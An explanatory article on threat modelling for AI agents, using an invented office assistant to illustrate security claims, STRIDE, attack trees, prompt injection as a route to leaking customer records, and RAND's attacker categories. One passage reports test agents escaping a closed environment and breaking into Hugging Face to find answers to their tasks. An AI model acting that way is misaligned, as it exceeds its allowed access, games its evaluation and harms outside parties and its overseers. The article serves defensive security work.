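# Security assurance and threat modelling for AI systems connected to networks

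## What a security claim says

Security assurance means giving good reasons to believe a computer system resists attack, and threat modelling means specifying which attacks it has to resist. Researchers and officials around the US military worked out much of the vocabulary of both between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, when many people first began to share one computer. Security engineers now apply that vocabulary to AI systems that read from the internet and act on it, and the terms mostly fit.

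The basic unit of security assurance is the security claim, a statement that a named system keeps a named property against a named attacker, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Writing one first requires a threat model, which describes the system, what in it is worth protecting, who might attack it, what abilities they might have, and which routes they might use.

### The five parts of a claim

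The claim "the system is secure" leaves out all five parts. A phone's lock, for example, probably keeps the owner's photographs from a thief who picks the phone up on a train. It does not keep them from a partner who knows the code, because the partner is a different attacker. It also does not protect copies the phone has already sent to an online account, which is outside the boundary the owner had in mind. Burglary safes illustrate the other parts. Independent laboratories attack them with stated tools and rate them by how many minutes they hold out. A fifteen-minute safe is therefore a sensible purchase where a guard arrives in ten minutes, but not for a house that is empty all weekend.

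The US National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) starts from the premise that anyone who calls a system secure has some criteria in mind, explicit or implicit. Implicit criteria cause trouble because the seller and the buyer may assume different ones.

The property has to be specific enough that two people looking at the same event would agree on whether it had failed. The boundary defines which components count as the system. Evaluators call everything inside it the target of evaluation. For AI systems, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, include the models, data pipelines, interfaces, operating environment and protective controls. They have not yet tried their framework on a working system, but the list helps identify when a firm has tested only its model and then made a claim about the whole product. The claim should describe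 the attacker's abilities and access, such as what the attacker can send, read, buy or log in to. The conditions are whatever the claimant assumes, such as a correct configuration or honest administrators. The claim also needs a time period, because both the software and its attackers change.

### Properties, weaknesses and boundaries

Most security properties concern confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can obtain information. Integrity means that nobody alters data or the system's behaviour without permission. Availability means that the system works for its legitimate users when they need it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists these as security goals alongside accountability, the ability to trace an action to whoever took it. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a Defense Science Board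 study of shared military computers, already divided a deliberate intruder's aims along these lines: to obtain information, to make the system work to his own advantage, or to make it unreliable or unusable for its proper operator. Strength in one property doesn't imply strength in the others, since a computer switched off in a vault keeps its data confidential but is unavailable to its users.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to break a property, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A window latch that does not catch is a vulnerability even if no burglar has tried the window. Once somebody knows how to lift the latch from outside with a ruler, that method is an exploit. The attacker is after the asset, which *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines as data, or the systems and applications that manage it.

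A trust boundary is where data or requests pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. A stranger's email crosses one when the mail server accepts it. The attack surface, as defined in NIST's *attack surface* entry, is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. It is easy to forget the points where data can get out, which is a bad mistake if the claim is about leaks.

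The trusted computing base, or TCB, consists of the parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on a part, whether or not that part deserves trust. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) called for a TCB that was as simple as its functions allowed and contained everything critical to protection, so that nobody would need to trust the elements outside it. It added that confidence in the TCB becomes harder to reach as its code grows.

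NIST's glossary defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Shukla and colleagues define AI security assurance as the confidence alone. This is less precise, because a good sales presentation also produces confidence. Assurance is distinct from security, since a system that nobody has examined may be secure but has no assurance. Evidence can also count against a claim or be insufficient to settle it.

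### What an AI agent consists of

An agent is an AI model inside software that lets it act through tools over several steps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. For example, somebody might ask an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model receives the request as text and replies with text that includes a call to a mail-search tool. The surrounding software runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. The next output may be a call to open a particular message, and the loop continues until the file exists.

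The model only turns text into more text. The surrounding software carries out the actions requested in that text, so it is the natural place for checks. Tools are what this software can operate, such as a mail program, a browser or a database. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that the tools use, and they determine what other systems will allow. Memory is whatever carries over from one step or one day to the next, so a sentence a stranger wrote on Monday can affect a task on Thursday. Network routes are the paths by which data enters and leaves.

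Prompt injection is text placed where an AI model will read it, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no account on the system; an email or a web page may be enough. It works because the user's request, the tool manuals and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts it should obey. Designers cannot rule out all instructions from outside material, because ordinary work depends on them. Tool documentation is supposed to change what an agent does, and an agent asked to summarise one software issue may legitimately go on to read another issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such adjustments from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem with web pages that load program code from elsewhere. A browser usually knows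 which address each script came from, and it confines the script in a sandbox, a closed-off space with limited rights. Agents have no dependable equivalent of either safeguard, and prompt injection may never be fully removable.

Older security terms fit AI agents less well. Engineers have traditionally built the trusted computing base (TCB) from parts that behave the same way every time. For example, once a hardware setting marks a region of memory as data, the processor will never run its contents as a program. In many agents, however, the TCB includes the model, and a model trained never to do something refrains only with some probability, which depends on the input.

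Least privilege, the rule of giving each component only the access its task needs, also becomes harder to apply. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it requires, but an agent's needs change with every request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent posting a comment on one issue in a software tracker needs access only to that issue and its comment box, not to the rest of the user's session. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its working context already contains text from outsiders.

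### An invented office assistant

In this invented example, a firm uses an agent of this kind as its office assistant. The assistant reads public web pages and 2,000 emails a day from outside the firm. It can query a database of 50,000 customer records, send email, and install software packages through a proxy, a server that fetches them on its behalf. The firm claims that for twelve months, no text written by an outsider will cause a customer record to reach an unapproved destination. The claim covers outsiders who can send email and publish web pages but have no help from inside the firm.

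| Part of the claim | The invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Property | No customer record reaches a destination that the firm has not approved |
| System boundary | The assistant as the firm runs it: model, surrounding software, tools, credentials, memory and network routes |
| Attacker | An outsider who can send email and publish web pages and has no inside help |
| Conditions | The assistant has only the tools and routes described, and the firm's list of approved destinations is correct |
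| Period | Twelve months |

The firm's one-sentence version left out the conditions, so the table has to supply them. The claim is also narrower than a customer might assume. It covers only confidentiality, so an email that tricked the assistant into deleting all 50,000 records would not violate it. The claim also doesn't cover an employee selling the customer list, or the assistant sending a record to the wrong person by mistake when no outsider's text caused the error. The outsider in the claim can publish web pages, but the wording does not mention publishing software packages, which the assistant also installs. The firm ought to decide whether that omission is deliberate.

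An attack can enter through the incoming mail, the web pages or the packages. Data can leave in the outgoing mail, but also in requests for web pages and requests that pass through the proxy. Whether the model belongs to the TCB depends on whether anything else checks the traffic on those routes. If nothing does, and one outside email in 10,000 contains a prompt injection aimed at the records, there are 73 attempts a year. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a checking component that is right 99% of the time. If the model resisted each attempt with that probability, independently of the others, it would have about a 48% chance (0.99^73) of resisting all 73. A real attacker would probably succeed more often than this, since they could resend any message that worked. If a separate program checked every outgoing transfer against the approved list, and no route went around it, the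 claim would still hold even if an email took over the model entirely.

### From the Ware report to the Orange Book

The idea of such a separate checker is more than fifty years old. In the 1960s defence agencies ran their computers in locked vaults, one batch of jobs after another, and relied mainly on physical isolation to protect them. That arrangement ended when machines began serving many users at once. In 1967 the Pentagon set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, and its report for the Defense Science Board followed in February 1970. Its main finding was a conditional claim that existing technology could provide an acceptably secure system in a closed environment, where cleared users sat at physically protected consoles on protected lines, but not in an open environment, with uncleared users on unprotected consoles and lines. The task force also noted that operating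 systems were too large for anyone to test under every set of conditions. The report was confidential at first, and RAND reissued it for the public in 1979.

The US Air Force still wanted what Ware's group had said it could not have, and in 1972 it commissioned a panel to study the problem. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), focused on a new attacker, the malicious user who has legitimate access and writes programs to seize control from inside. Designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign setting in which violations were accidents. "Tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to expose their weaknesses, had by then succeeded in every attempt that the panel knew of. Anderson nevertheless considered them a poor test, because the results depended on who was on the team and repairing the flaws it found gave no assurance that it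 had found them all. If a team failed, Anderson concluded only that the system's security was unknown. That last judgement seems too severe, because a skilled team's failure is surely some evidence of security, though it is difficult to say how much.

Anderson's panel wanted builders to define the threats first and then design the system around a reference monitor, the component that checks each requested action against the policy before it happens. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must check every request by every route (which engineers now call complete mediation), and it must be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and testing are complete. The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was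 acting for a user. The operating system as a whole could not qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse.

The Department of Defense turned these ideas into a rating scheme in 1983, in the *Criteria* known as the Orange Book, and revised it in 1985. Division D was for systems that failed to meet the requirements of any higher class. Division C required controls that let users decide who could see their files. In division B the system itself enforced labels such as "Secret", regardless of users' preferences, and division A added formal verification of the design. The scheme separated security features from assurance requirements. In the lower classes assurance came mostly from testing, but no test of such complex systems could be exhaustive, so the higher classes relied increasingly on the design's structure and analysis of it. A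 rating was not approval for any particular use. The department left that decision to the officials responsible for each installation, who knew its users and surroundings.

Steven Lipner, who sat on Anderson's panel and reviewed the Orange Book before publication, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that officials expected manufacturers to start in division C and move up to higher divisions. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached class B2 or higher, while twelve evaluations had been completed at C2, the upper class of division C. Commercial customers had no use for enforced labels, and evaluators and manufacturers argued at length over what phrases such as "named objects" covered. The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) concluded that the scheme could be "only an interim stage". An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced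 it at the end of the 1990s and at first worked in much the same way, requiring extensive design documents. Lipner credits the Orange Book with pushing most major manufacturers to build in basic access controls, though he leaves open whether they would have done so anyway. But in the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and it became clear that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

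## Building a threat model, step by step

The attacker in the office assistant's security claim is an outsider who can send email and publish web pages, but the threat model has to work out how that person might get hold of a customer record. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners and researchers, organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the work was good enough. According to Tufts University, the group formed in 2020, and the questions first appeared in a book by one of its members, Adam Shostack. The questions don't prescribe a method, and the several methods for answering the second one tend to find different problems.

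### Drawing the system

Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison answer the first question with lists of users, active components, data and trust boundaries. A data-flow diagram shows these on one page. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes the diagram's four kinds of element. External entities are people or outside systems, processes are running software, data stores are places where data rests, and data flows are the arrows that connect them.

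The invented office assistant has four external entities: the firm's staff, outside correspondents, public websites, and the public registry that software packages come from. Its four processes are the model, the software around the model, the mail server and the package proxy. Its two data stores are the customer database and the assistant's memory. The surrounding software exchanges data with the staff, the model, the memory, the database, the mail server, the websites and the proxy. The mail server also exchanges data with outside correspondents, and the proxy with the registry. These nine two-way links count as 18 data flows, which brings the total to 28 elements.

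Three trust boundaries are easy to place: where email arrives, where web pages arrive, and where the proxy fetches packages. A fourth lies between the model and the software around it, because the model's output may reflect a stranger's email. When it does, a request from the model to send a message deserves no more trust than the email did. A team could easily miss this boundary and put both the model and the software on the trusted side, since the model is part of the firm's own system.

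Scandariato and colleagues have the analyst write down assumptions at this stage, because these assumptions determine which threats apply. If the firm assumes that its mail server verifies every sender, the analyst removes forged senders from the list of threats and has to restore them if the assumption turns out to be false.

### Six kinds of threat

Microsoft's STRIDE method is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. A chart shows which to consider for each kind of element: spoofing and repudiation for external entities; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data flows and data stores; and all six for processes. For the assistant's 28 elements, that makes 92 questions, 54 of them about data flows. The table applies the six categories to two of the trust boundaries.

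| Category | Meaning | Email coming in | Packages and the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or program | A stranger writes under a supplier's name | A hostile server poses as the registry |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | Text from an email enters the assistant's memory and alters later tasks | Someone alters a package before the proxy fetches it |
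| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | The logs don't show which email led to a database query | The proxy's log names the assistant but not the task behind a request |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains data they should not have | The assistant replies to a stranger with a customer record | A record leaves the firm inside a request to the proxy |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose access | A flood of email keeps the assistant busy | The proxy fails and tasks stop |
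| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the rules deny them | A stranger's text directs tools that only staff should direct | Code in a package runs with the assistant's credentials |

Prompt injection has no STRIDE category of its own. It isn't tampering, because nobody has altered the email, and it may not be spoofing, because the sender may be who they claim to be. It fits best under elevation of privilege, but the chart applies that category only to processes. An analyst who treated the incoming email as a data flow would check for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and could miss the main danger. They would find it only when they examined the surrounding software or the model, and only if they remembered where the input came from.

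A variant called STRIDE per interaction might help here. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) contrasts it with the per-element version just described. The analyst looks at what could go wrong between a pair of components, rather than at each component alone. At the boundary between the model and the surrounding software, the analyst asks whether the software can tell a request that began with an employee from one that began with a stranger's email, which it usually can't.

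Tools can be spoofed too. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) examined the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. The protocol does not require a check that ties each tool to its provider's identity, so an agent connected to several tool servers can run a tool from the wrong one. Anbiaee and colleagues measured this under several rules for deciding which server should answer a call. If the office assistant gets its tools this way, each tool server needs to appear separately on the diagram.

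### Starting from components, attackers or assets

STRIDE starts from the components, so it is thorough but poor for setting priorities. The analyst asks the same three questions about a data flow carrying lunch menus as about one carrying customer records. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, students drew diagrams averaging 14 elements, and an exhaustive analysis would have produced 214 threats on average. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. A component-by-component analysis can also miss an attack that combines several small weaknesses in different places.

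A team can instead begin with an attacker and ask what that person wants and can do. The team can then work through the attack as a story and rule out anything the attacker couldn't carry out, provided it has judged their abilities correctly. This approach tends to miss anyone the team didn't imagine, such as the package publishers whom the firm left out of its claim.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) that a threat model should start from assets. They object to checking, one known attack at a time, whether each step would work on the product, because the defender must re-examine the product for every new attack and see inside parts that somebody else built, such as a purchased model. In their method, the defender examines the product once and records how much control an attacker could gain over each asset. The defender then compares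 that record with a library of attacks, each described by the minimum control it requires. A new attack requires a new library entry but no change to the product's record.

For a purchased part, the defender writes down what an attacker might already have done to it and gives reasons, such as the supplier's reputation or documents showing where the part came from. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list eight types of AI asset:

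- inputs
- outputs
- explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- hyperparameters, the settings that govern a model's design and training
- the criteria for validating and monitoring the system
- the results of that validation and monitoring

They also replace the usual categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability with nine finer degrees of control. One of these, "contribute", means being able to add to an asset but not read it. Prompt injection requires only this degree of control over the input. The office assistant's attacker, for example, is a stranger who controls every word of their own email but cannot see the employee's request.

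Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' worked examples include a coding agent that installs software packages. An outsider publishes a package under the same name as one of the firm's private packages, and the agent installs the outsider's version. The office assistant's team should add this attack to its list of threats, because the assistant also installs packages. But the method's eight asset types describe the AI more than the business around it. Customer records would appear only as data passing through the model's input, and the ability to send email in the firm's name might not appear at all. The researchers intend their method to add to a firm's existing security analysis, and they support it with examples rather than a measured comparison.

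*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, provides better evidence for considering assets early. It compares STRIDE with an extended version, eSTRIDE, in two industrial case studies. With eSTRIDE, analysts first work out which assets matter, then follow attack scenarios through the diagram and set priorities as they go. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with both methods, but found twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE. Two case studies are a small sample, and because eSTRIDE changes several things at once, the gain may not come from the asset analysis alone.

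The Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques, and recommends representing a system in several ways because no single representation is ideal. For the office assistant, a sensible order would be to start with the customer records, trace every route they could leave by, and then check the remaining components for anything the tracing missed.

### What the catalogues add

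Public catalogues list attacks that a team may never have encountered. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe ATLAS as arranging techniques by their place in an attack, from reconnaissance through to exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. This helps a team that has thought about how an attacker gets in but not about what happens next. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists ten risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top. Its separate list for agents includes misuse of tools and poisoned memory, so a team that had assumed the assistant's memory was harmless would have reason to look at it again.

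A list of risks doesn't show how the parts of a particular system connect. "Sensitive information disclosure" is a risk for any system that holds sensitive information, but only someone who knows the office assistant can notice that its package proxy could also be used to send out customer records.

How serious a threat is depends on the setting, so a list of threats cannot settle it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) combines STRIDE with OWASP's categories for language-model systems and scores each threat for severity. Token wasting, in which an attacker makes the model use processing power needlessly, scored higher in one scenario than in the general analysis because in that scenario the attacker needed no special privileges. A firm that copied the general score into its own threat model would also adopt its assumption about the attacker's privileges.

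### Deciding what to do, with an attack tree

Once a team has listed the threats, it can respond to each one by removing the feature that creates it, adding a control, passing the cost to somebody else through a contract or insurance, or accepting the risk. If nobody needs the office assistant to install packages, removing that ability costs less than defending it. An attack tree can help with the harder decisions about where to spend money first.

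An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches down into ways of reaching it. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, so an attacker who wants to save money takes the cheapest, and the node's cost is the lowest of its branches' costs. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch, so the node's cost is the sum of its branches' costs.

The goal here is to get a customer record to a destination that the firm has not approved. The top of the tree is an OR node with three routes, and all the prices are invented:

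- An injected email costs $2,000 to develop, and finding an open channel to carry the record out costs $3,000. The attacker needs both, so this is an AND node with a cost of $5,000.
- Stealing a staff member's credential and logging in with it costs $8,000.
- Compromising the package proxy costs $60,000.

The cheapest attack therefore costs min(2,000 + 3,000, 8,000, 60,000) = $5,000. Suppose the firm closes the open channel with egress control (rules on where the assistant may send data), raising the cost of that step from $3,000 to $40,000. The email route now costs $42,000, and stealing the credential becomes the cheapest attack at $8,000. The firm has made one step $37,000 more expensive, but the cost of the cheapest attack has risen by only $3,000. Protecting the credential would be a better next investment, because until stealing it costs more than $42,000, each dollar added to that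 cost adds a dollar to the cost of the cheapest attack.

The tree also exposes a gap in the claim, which covers only attackers who cannot log in as an employee. The firm could close the channel and meet the claim for the full twelve months, yet still lose customer records through the cheapest remaining route. It should either widen the claim or tell its customers what the claim leaves out.

The cost figures are the weak point of the method. A successful prompt injection has no standard price, and the cost depends on who is attacking. An attacker who already has a stolen password pays nothing for it. If someone breaks the proxy's software, they might reuse the work against a hundred firms that run it, which would cut the cost per firm from $60,000 to $600.

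Analysts can check how wrong a figure would have to be to change the decision. Before the firm closes the channel, the two cheapest routes cost $5,000 and $8,000. Such guesses can easily be off by the $3,000 between them, so their order means little. After the firm closes it, the credential costs less than a fifth as much as the next route, so even a fairly bad guess would not change the conclusion. A forgotten branch is harder to allow for. Adding a branch to an OR node can lower the minimum but never raise it, so even with perfect prices the tree gives only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack.

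### How much people miss

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) words the last question as "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto's version adds "enough", which allows for the fact that the work has to stop somewhere. Experiments suggest that teams can't tell how much they have overlooked, which makes it harder to decide whether they have done enough.

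Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a newspaper publishing system that had no security controls. The study measured precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team found. Average precision was 0.81, and average recall was 0.36. A typical team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version with login and authorisation controls, and precision and recall were slightly lower, at 0.76 and 0.31.

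The teams' results varied enormously. One found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and both their questionnaires and their final exams suggested that they didn't realise how much they had missed.

Scandariato and colleagues counted missed threats against a catalogue of Microsoft's threat trees. The student teams had this catalogue to consult, yet they overlooked about two thirds of the applicable threats in it. The figure excludes threats absent from the catalogue, and there may be many of those for a system as new as an AI agent. If the office assistant's team performed like these students and found 20 valid threats, it would have missed about 36 others covered by the catalogue.

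Choosing a different version of STRIDE does not seem to solve this. Tuma and Scandariato had 110 master's students each use one of two variants, STRIDE per element or STRIDE per interaction. Precision did not differ significantly (0.62 per element and 0.58 per interaction), but recall did. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system. Precision was lower, at 0.40 per element and 0.43 per interaction, and again did not differ significantly between the variants. The replication did not measure recall.

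Pairs in the replication ranged from no correct threats to a precision of 0.87, so the variation between pairs was far greater than the gap between methods. One pair submitted 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. Some errors reflect strict marking, because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students hadn't described it or stated their assumptions. Teams in the original study were also larger and had about twice as long.

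Professionals would presumably do better than students, but perhaps not by much, since security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results in the industrial studies by Tuma and colleagues. The safest approach is probably to have two teams work separately and compare their lists, because a threat that only one team found is evidence that the other missed something.

Language models could serve as the second team. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight fairly small open models in 52 configurations. The models read descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and assigned each to one or more STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable, and extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently help. Some answers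 contained categories that don't exist, or explanations that contradicted the category assigned.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested eight small language models on six threats, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that current models have fundamental limitations at this work. The test did not include the most capable models of 2026. It also covered only classification, whereas the students' main difficulty was finding threats. A firm could reasonably ask a strong model to suggest threats that its team has overlooked, as long as somebody checks each suggestion and nobody takes a short list as a sign that the system is safe.

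### How threat models fail in use

A good threat model can still go wrong after the team finishes it. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a case study that identified 21 challenges to threat modelling at a company with five agile projects, in which teams build software in short cycles. Mbaka and Tuma also cite interviews at other agile organisations. People there valued STRIDE despite the manual effort, but found that developers lacked the expertise and that systematic analysis fitted poorly with the way they worked.

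Diagrams quickly go out of date as a system changes. If somebody gives the office assistant a calendar tool in March, a diagram from January will not show that outsiders can now reach the model through meeting invitations. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) proposes linking each element of the design to the code that implements it, so that a program can compare the data flows in the two. This would catch the new calendar tool. It would help less with an agent's behaviour, because the model selects which tools to combine at run time, so the team would also need to compare the diagram with logs of what the assistant did.

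Teams often leave shared services off the diagram because they belong to another team. The diagram described earlier omits the firm's login service, even though the $8,000 route runs through it. It also omits the log store, which may well hold copies of every customer record the assistant has looked up. A team can find such gaps by asking what else each component needs in order to work, and where its data goes besides the places on the diagram.

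Finally, each threat on the list needs an owner. The Manifesto calls it "admiration for the problem" when teams analyse a problem without looking for practical solutions. Suppose the firm's spreadsheet lists a leak of customer records through the package proxy as a high risk. The people who run the assistant may assume that the network team will deal with it, while the network team has never seen the spreadsheet. The entry should name one person with the authority to change the proxy and record that person's decision, a date, and the test that will show whether the change worked.

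## Choosing which attackers to plan for

The cost estimates in an attack tree apply to one imagined attacker and would differ for another. A team can describe an attacker by their goal, knowledge of the system, starting access, budget, patience, and maximum number of attempts. Leaving out one of these can make the limits on the others meaningless.

Suppose an injected email has a 1% chance of working on the office assistant if its author knows the assistant's design, and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Both figures are invented, and the calculation treats attempts as independent. After 459 emails, the informed attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success and the uninformed attacker has a 37% chance. The uninformed attacker can also reach 99% by sending 4,590 emails. Spread over a year, that is fewer than 13 a day among the 2,000 that arrive daily from outside, so the volume alone would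 probably not reveal the attack. Assuming that attackers don't know the design therefore does little to limit their chance of success unless the threat model also limits the number of attempts.

The attacker's goal also matters, because it affects how many records they need. A criminal who sells customer lists needs thousands, while someone looking for an ex-partner's new address needs one. The firm has claimed that no record will leak, so the claim has to hold against both.

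### Positions and resources

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, sort adversaries by what each one controls. Their paper adapts a response to NIST from Perplexity, which runs AI agents for millions of users. They would call the outsider in the office assistant's claim an external content provider, someone who controls a web page, an email or anything else the agent will read. This attacker needs the least access, and almost anyone can become one.

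A component provider supplies the model, a tool or a package, which the customer already trusts to some extent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, accepts third-party add-ons called skills. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. An attacker can also break into an honest supplier, which looks the same to the customer.

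Insiders already have access that an outsider would have to gain. Li and colleagues count developers and operators who introduce weaknesses by mistake as insiders. Their other two classes of attacker are people on the network path and people with access to a user's device. A malicious user types instructions straight into the agent. Such a user of the office assistant would be an insider, because only employees use it, but anyone can use a public chatbot.

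Criminal groups and states also belong in a threat model, but they differ from other attackers mainly in their resources. A state can send an email just as a teenager can, so the team needs to specify both the attacker's position and their resources, such as "someone who can only send email, with a month and $10,000 to spend".

### Harm that nobody asked for

The agent itself can also cause the harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. They were looking for answers to their test tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198.

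Pirch and colleagues' threat model covers this case without a separate entry. They treat the model as completely untrusted, like a computer user who might fall for a phishing email, and require the surrounding software to enforce its rules whatever the model outputs. They have manipulation by outsiders in mind, but a check on outgoing data works the same way whether a stranger's email or the model's own persistence led to the request.

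Li and colleagues separate adversaries from "system failures", such as model errors, faulty tools, and recovery routines that repeat an action after a crash. The separation is useful partly because the remedies differ. Filtering strangers' email, for example, won't fix a faulty recovery routine. A firm can also estimate the rate of ordinary accidents from normal use, whereas an attacker looks for unusual cases. This second advantage shrinks as agents become more capable, because an agent that keeps looking for a way round an obstacle will find unusual cases too. It seems best to consider accidents and attacks together when designing barriers, but separately when investigating failures.

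If the firm's file store is down and the office assistant uploads customer records to a public file-sharing site to finish a report, the firm's claim still holds, because no outsider's text caused the leak. The customers' records are exposed all the same. The firm could instead claim that no customer record will reach an unapproved destination through the assistant, whatever the cause.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

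The best-known scale of attackers for AI companies comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on preventing theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. It ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker with the same number. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so the table gives only examples of what each one adds.

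| Attacker | Roughly comparable effort | What the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: multi-factor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack infrastructure | SL2: weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, mandatory outside reviews |
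| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
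| OC5: top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each category of attacker. RAND generally added a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for it. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic protection, so an attacker who can try many times has better odds than the score reflects.

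The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND has since extended the scheme but kept the same five attackers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which people can give away in conversation. They rename the original levels "weight security levels", add five "insight security levels" and list 44 attack routes. Experts judged several of these routes, including exposed passwords, configuration mistakes and compromised software supply chains, feasible even for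 OC1 because they depend more on the defender's lapses than on the attacker's skill.

The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for the top level and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on the buildings, hardware and staff that companies must plan years ahead. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

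For a firm like the one in the example, RAND's attacker categories are more useful than its security levels, because the firm can compare the attackers' budgets with the costs in its attack tree. It can't simply adopt a security level, since the levels are for protecting weights and RAND's list of attacks leaves out prompt injection unless it leads to running code. Before the firm closes the open channel, the cheapest attack costs $5,000, which is too much for OC1 but affordable for OC2. Closing the channel leaves the $8,000 credential theft, which is still within OC2's $10,000 budget. The firm puts attacks beyond that budget only if it also makes the theft cost more than $10,000.

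### How much to assume

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply this principle well beyond ciphers. Pirch and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows an agent's full source code and default configuration, including the names of its tools and the location of its logs. They say this is standard practice in operating-system security, and the assumption is easy to accept for open-source agents, whose code anyone can read.

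Assuming that attackers know the design is also sensible for closed products. Designs leak, former employees talk, and an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it. A firm can change a leaked password, but if its defence depends on a secret design, it may have to rebuild the product after a leak.

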